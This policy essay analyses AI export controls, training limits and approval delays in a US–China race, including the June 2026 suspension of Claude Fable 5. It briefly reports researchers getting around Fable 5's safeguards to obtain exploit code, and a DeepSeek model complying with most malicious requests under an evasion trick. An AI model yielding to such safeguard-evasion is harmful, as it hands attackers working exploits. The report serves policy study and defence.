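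Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for leading American developers, a limit could at most halve their pace, and a competitor outside the agreement would gain about six months on them every year. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to those developers. Under a limit, they would put more effort into post-training, which could make the limit less effective. On the other hand, some of the open models probably learned from stronger closed ones, and the leading developers would have no stronger model to copy.

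In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a limit despite finding further problems. A developer could evade it with a model that never produced the letter "Z", which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies would also build up better training methods that they could not yet use, and a rival that stole those methods could overtake the companies that had kept to the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pre-training algorithms too, which brings their preferred version closer to MIRI's.

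They also point out that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance. A third party could run one shared test on every participating company's models, but a company that refused would have no reason to hand over its base model. A government could still estimate that company's compute from its chips and electricity use, but it could not measure the model's perplexity without a law that gave inspectors access to the model.

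## Whether the lead is long enough to cover approval delays

If its rival keeps up its usual pace, a developer with an eight-month lead can pause work twice for three months each time and still be ahead, but a third pause would use up the lead. Eight months is at the upper end of most 2026 estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Approval that delays only a model's release uses up much less of the lead. People also disagree about whether a longer lead would make AI development safer. The best-known formal argument that it would is a short model of a technology race.

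### Why a larger lead might be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

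A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when µ is small, a team can win by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the extra risk costs it ε. The gain and the loss balance when

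*s* = µ ÷ (*en*).

More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. Call it Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, and the leader chooses the highest level at which this isn't worth the runner-up's while:

leader's safety = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it is 0.4 ahead, the chance falls to 60 per cent. This formalises the claim that a lead gives the leader time for safety.

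The next table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with enmity at 1.

| µ | Teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

The risk is higher with five teams than with two in every column. It also rises when teams know each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take chances. Publishing accurate measurements of each developer's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, but regulators need those measurements to judge how long an approval can safely take.

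In the paper's model, adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites this exception in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* to question whether a large American lead is safer.

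The exception is narrow. With enmity at 0.5, the setting Armstrong and colleagues use to illustrate it, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8. Above that value, the chance of disaster is about 5 per cent or less with either two or five teams. The exception also applies only if teams don't know how strong their rivals are, whereas AI developers can see one another's scores on public benchmarks within days of a release.

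The model's assumptions about the race are a better reason to doubt that it applies. In it, the first team to finish wins everything, each team knows exactly how much danger it adds by cutting corners, and no team gets better or worse during the race. Real developers compete for customers with a series of AI systems, and they disagree about how dangerous those systems are. A developer that thinks the danger is small will not use a longer lead to reduce it.

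In the model, the lead is also measured over the runner-up, whoever that is. The best Chinese AI model ranked only twelfth on Artificial Analysis' index in early December, so a leading American developer's closest rivals are other American developers, which export controls don't restrain. In the model, therefore, limiting China's access to chips makes an American leader safer only if something else restrains its American rivals. An approval scheme that bound all the American developers could do this, and the relevant lead would then be that group's lead over the best developer outside it.

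### Converting a chip shortage into months

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a lead a chip advantage can support. Let *f* be the rival's compute as a fraction of the leader's. Let *g* be the factor by which both developers' effective compute grows each year, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. The rival reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when *f* × *g*ᵗ = 1, so

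lag in years = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*g*).

With *f* = 0.1 and *g* = 7.5, the lag is about 14 months. With *g* = 20 it is about nine.

These inputs are illustrative, but earlier estimates suggest a reasonable range. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites a study's projection that America will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. That would make *f* about 0.09. For *g*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's raw AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. Multiplying that by a 2.8-fold annual improvement in algorithms gives 7.3. The size of training runs grew faster over the long run, at about fourfold a year, and using that rate instead gives a *g* of 11.2.

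The next table shows the lag in months for three compute shortfalls. The smallest and largest match the forecasts that, at the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 times as much compute as ByteDance's main AI team and 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

| Rival's share of the leader's compute | *g* = 7.5 | *g* = 11.2 | *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| 1/10 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 9.2 |
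| 1/36 | 21.3 | 17.8 | 14.4 |

For DeepSeek, the formula predicts a lag of 14 to 21 months, but V4 Pro was only eight months behind in the US government's tests. The formula leaves out copying from stronger models, which probably explains much of the difference. It also assumes that both developers put the same share of their chips into training, that their chips and algorithms improve at the same rate, and that talent and data make no difference. It is therefore better for comparing policies than for predicting a particular company's lag.

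Tightening the limit on chips enough to halve the rival's compute would lengthen its lag by ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years, which is four months at *g* = 7.5 and less than three at *g* = 20. A government would therefore have to halve the rival's chips to offset roughly one three-month approval delay, and halve them again to offset the next.

### What different delays cost

Suppose a regulator stops all of a developer's training and research for three months after every six months of development. In each nine-month cycle, the developer does six months of work while an unconstrained competitor does nine, so the developer's lead shrinks by three months. An eight-month lead falls to five months after nine months and to two after 18. It runs out during the third stop, 26 months after the scheme began. A four-month lead, at the short end of the 2026 estimates, would last 16 months.

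This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that a stopped developer gains nothing while it waits. The chips it had ordered would keep arriving, and its next training run could be larger. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve 2.8-fold each year, extra compute accounts for about 57 per cent of progress on a logarithmic scale. A developer that loses only the other 43 per cent during a stop falls back by 1.3 months each time, so its eight-month lead would last about five years. However, it would need enough money to keep buying chips at the usual rate, and a long series of delays could reduce its income.

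Chip limits could also slow the competitor. A developer that stops for approval for three months in every nine works at two-thirds of its normal speed, so it keeps its lead if the controls slow its rival by the same proportion. If losing its overseas chips cut Moonshot to half speed, the worse of the two cases considered earlier, the developer's lead would grow by a month and a half every nine months.

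Delaying only the release has a much smaller effect, since training continues. Even if every release waited three months, the lead of the developer's public models would shrink only once, from eight months to five. The developer still loses sales during the wait, and some customers may sign with a competitor. A rival that relies on copying also has to wait for the new model.

A scheme therefore causes the least delay if it does most of its checking before release and stops training only when a developer finds something seriously wrong. But a release rule would not prevent dangers that arise before release, such as a company using a dangerous model for its own research or somebody stealing it.

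### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American order of June 2026 is an example of an actual delay. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

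Three days later, Anthropic received the letter barring foreign users and switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the order denied foreign users abilities they could already get from a Chinese company.

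Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), which cited a letter seen by Bloomberg News. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

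Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the danger as minor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. But the government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the case, so outsiders could not check the reasons for it.

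Even if Anthropic had halted all its research during the 18-day stoppage, it would have lost only about 7 per cent of an eight-month lead. The order did not forbid training, but it barred the company's foreign employees from using the two models, which may have slowed their work. The commercial effect was larger, because Fable 5 was unavailable for about half of the 37 days between its first going on sale and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July.

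Uncertainty may have done more harm than the delay. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, but the order came anyway. A company can plan for a review that always takes three months much more easily than for a letter that could arrive without warning and stop sales for an unknown time. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the situation an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and noted that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers.

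Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases if a law set out a transparent and fair process for doing so. It argued that applying the standard behind the June order to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every narrow way around its safeguards. The company has since promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

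Writing for CSIS about the case, William Reinsch doubts that any technical fix to the safeguards will be permanent. He compares the competition to a marathon, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and he prefers running faster. An approval scheme at least sometimes slows a developer down, so its supporters depend more on holding back rivals than he would like.

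### Would developers use a lead for safety?

In *2028*, published a month before the order, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but would have to stop smuggling, rentals of overseas chips and distillation. In the paper's hopeful scenario, American developers release a much more capable model in 2028 and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. In its other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, so companies on both sides feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

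The formula above supports the lower end of that range. With 11 times as much compute and a *g* of 11.2, the lead would be 12 months. A 24-month lead would require 125 times as much compute, or 56 times as much if *g* were 7.5. Anthropic expects the advantage to compound, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and use AI for more of their research. That could lengthen the lead, but the paper does not calculate by how much.

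Each extra three months of lead would cover one more of the stops described earlier. Under that scheme, a 12-month lead would last three years and a 24-month lead would last six.

Anthropic also argues that it matters who is ahead. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures support keeping such developers behind, but they don't show that the leaders would use the extra time carefully.

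Critics can point to Anthropic's own record. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February dropped this commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

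The old promise was weaker than many people thought because it always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor heading for catastrophe. The second let it do so if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

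In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. If they are right, export controls would mainly give American companies more room to race each other.

In the February policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". This is what supporters of the controls want a leader to do. However, the policy does not say how long a significant lead is, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has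 one. The promise also depends on a lead over every competitor, including OpenAI and Google, so a wider gap with China alone would not trigger it.

"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. According to Williams and Freund, it means a model that could take over or greatly speed up the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where rapid advances might endanger international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

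Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is one good example of a developer using a lead for caution. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected organisations instead of the public, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had been about to release an open-weight model of the same quality, defenders would have had far less time.

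But Anthropic delayed only the release. It kept developing models and released Mythos 5 in June. The example therefore suggests that a developer with a lead may accept a limited release, but it provides little evidence about whether that developer would stop training.

An approval scheme would partly answer the critics, because it would require developers to use some of the lead for testing when they might otherwise use it to race. The scheme in turn depends on the controls, because a government may be unwilling to keep it if there is no lead.

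### How soon the lead has to matter

Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how soon AI will become powerful enough to change the balance between countries. Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman set out the choice in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, as Brookings recounts. If superintelligence is achievable, they argue, rivals will find it hard to imitate quickly, and Washington should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". If progress levels off, the case for such strict controls is weaker.

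Tarun Chhabra, who heads national security policy at Anthropic and worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, predicted transformative capabilities within about three years in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded in September 2025. On this view, the controls only have to work until then, so it matters little that China will eventually make its own advanced chips. He also thinks that selling American chips to China would not stop it from trying to make its own, since its usual practice is to buy a technology until it can make it and then push out the foreign supplier.

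Ding considers the short window implausible. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and *2028* now gives a later date. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that each spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the early benefit of the controls shrinks and their side effects on Chinese chipmaking matter more.

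A reader objects in a comment that the article barely considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Claude does a fast-growing share of Anthropic's model development, which supports the objection. Ding may still be right that armies and companies will be slow to use new AI, but research inside an AI company depends much less on the habits of other organisations.

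How much lead the approvals use up also depends on how long the most dangerous period lasts. If it lasts two years, an eight-month lead is enough for the scheme of three-month stops described above. If the scheme has to run for ten years, the stops would use up 39 months of lead in the simple calculation, which is more than even Anthropic thinks possible. The government would then have to keep renewing the lead with new controls, or get its competitors to accept similar rules.

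Faster progress also means that a competitor gains more during each month of waiting. During a two-month delay, its effective compute grows by 40 per cent if *g* is 7.5 and by 65 per cent if *g* is 20. Acceleration therefore makes controls more valuable, but it also makes any fixed waiting period harder to sustain.

### Whether controls make an agreement with China harder

If China accepted similar limits, American developers would not need a lead to cover approvals. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if governments want to use the chips to check compliance. An agreement to limit training would need some way to inspect chips in China. American companies could build checks into chips they sold there, but not into the Huawei chips that Chinese developers use instead. Ding accepts that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, and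 complains mainly that Anthropic does not acknowledge it.

A larger lead could also make the terms of a pause harder to settle. Beijing is unlikely to sign an agreement that keeps its developers permanently behind, so an equal limit would have to let China catch up before both sides stopped. Washington would give up fairly little if its lead were six months but a great deal if it were two years, so more effective export controls would increase how much it had to concede.

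Anthropic takes the opposite view. It supports talks with Chinese experts about shared risks, and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, since that gives Beijing a reason to cooperate. If the American government relaxed its controls without getting anything in return, it would lose this leverage and might still not want a pause. It could instead offer to relax them as part of an agreement. That would show Beijing what it could gain by joining, though the offer would work only if Beijing believed Washington would keep its promise.

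Export controls have clearly not prevented all cooperation between the US and China. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In late November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, even as Washington tightened a ban on Chinese companies (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). That agreement came less than two weeks after BIS issued its rule on rented chips. But neither agreement limits how either country trains AI, and a shared limit on training would require far more trust than a channel for reporting incidents.

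### Chinese retaliation

China can also respond to chip controls by withholding materials that American industry needs. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China then imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Tan attributes the limits partly to the new controls and partly to American tariffs, while Wu mentions only the tariffs. China makes 93 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, and the American defence industry depends on them.

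Under a one-year truce, Washington suspended the subsidiary rule and Beijing suspended its new limits. The threat had therefore led the US government to withdraw an export control within months. At the September 2026 summit, the two countries extended the truce by two months but were still discussing how to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels".

The episode can also support the case for controls. Tan notes that the power to grant or refuse chip licences gave the Trump administration something to trade for continued access to rare earths. If it had already allowed unrestricted sales, it would have had less to offer. Tan warns that this leverage is declining as Beijing requires Chinese companies to use more domestic chips.

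Chhabra (2025) warned a Senate committee against making such trades routinely. The United States would supply its most advanced technology, and in return Chinese officials would issue licences for basic commodities a few at a time. The arrangement would last only until China could make the technology itself. The United States and its allies could instead develop their own supplies of rare earths and magnets, but new mines and factories take years to build.

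A developer that needs regulatory approval could lose its lead because of a trade negotiation. If Washington gave up the November rule on rented chips in exchange for magnets, Chinese developers could go back to renting large clusters abroad within weeks, while the developer awaiting approval might still have months of approvals ahead of it. A regulator that bases waiting periods on the current lead would need a way to shorten them if the controls behind that lead ended.
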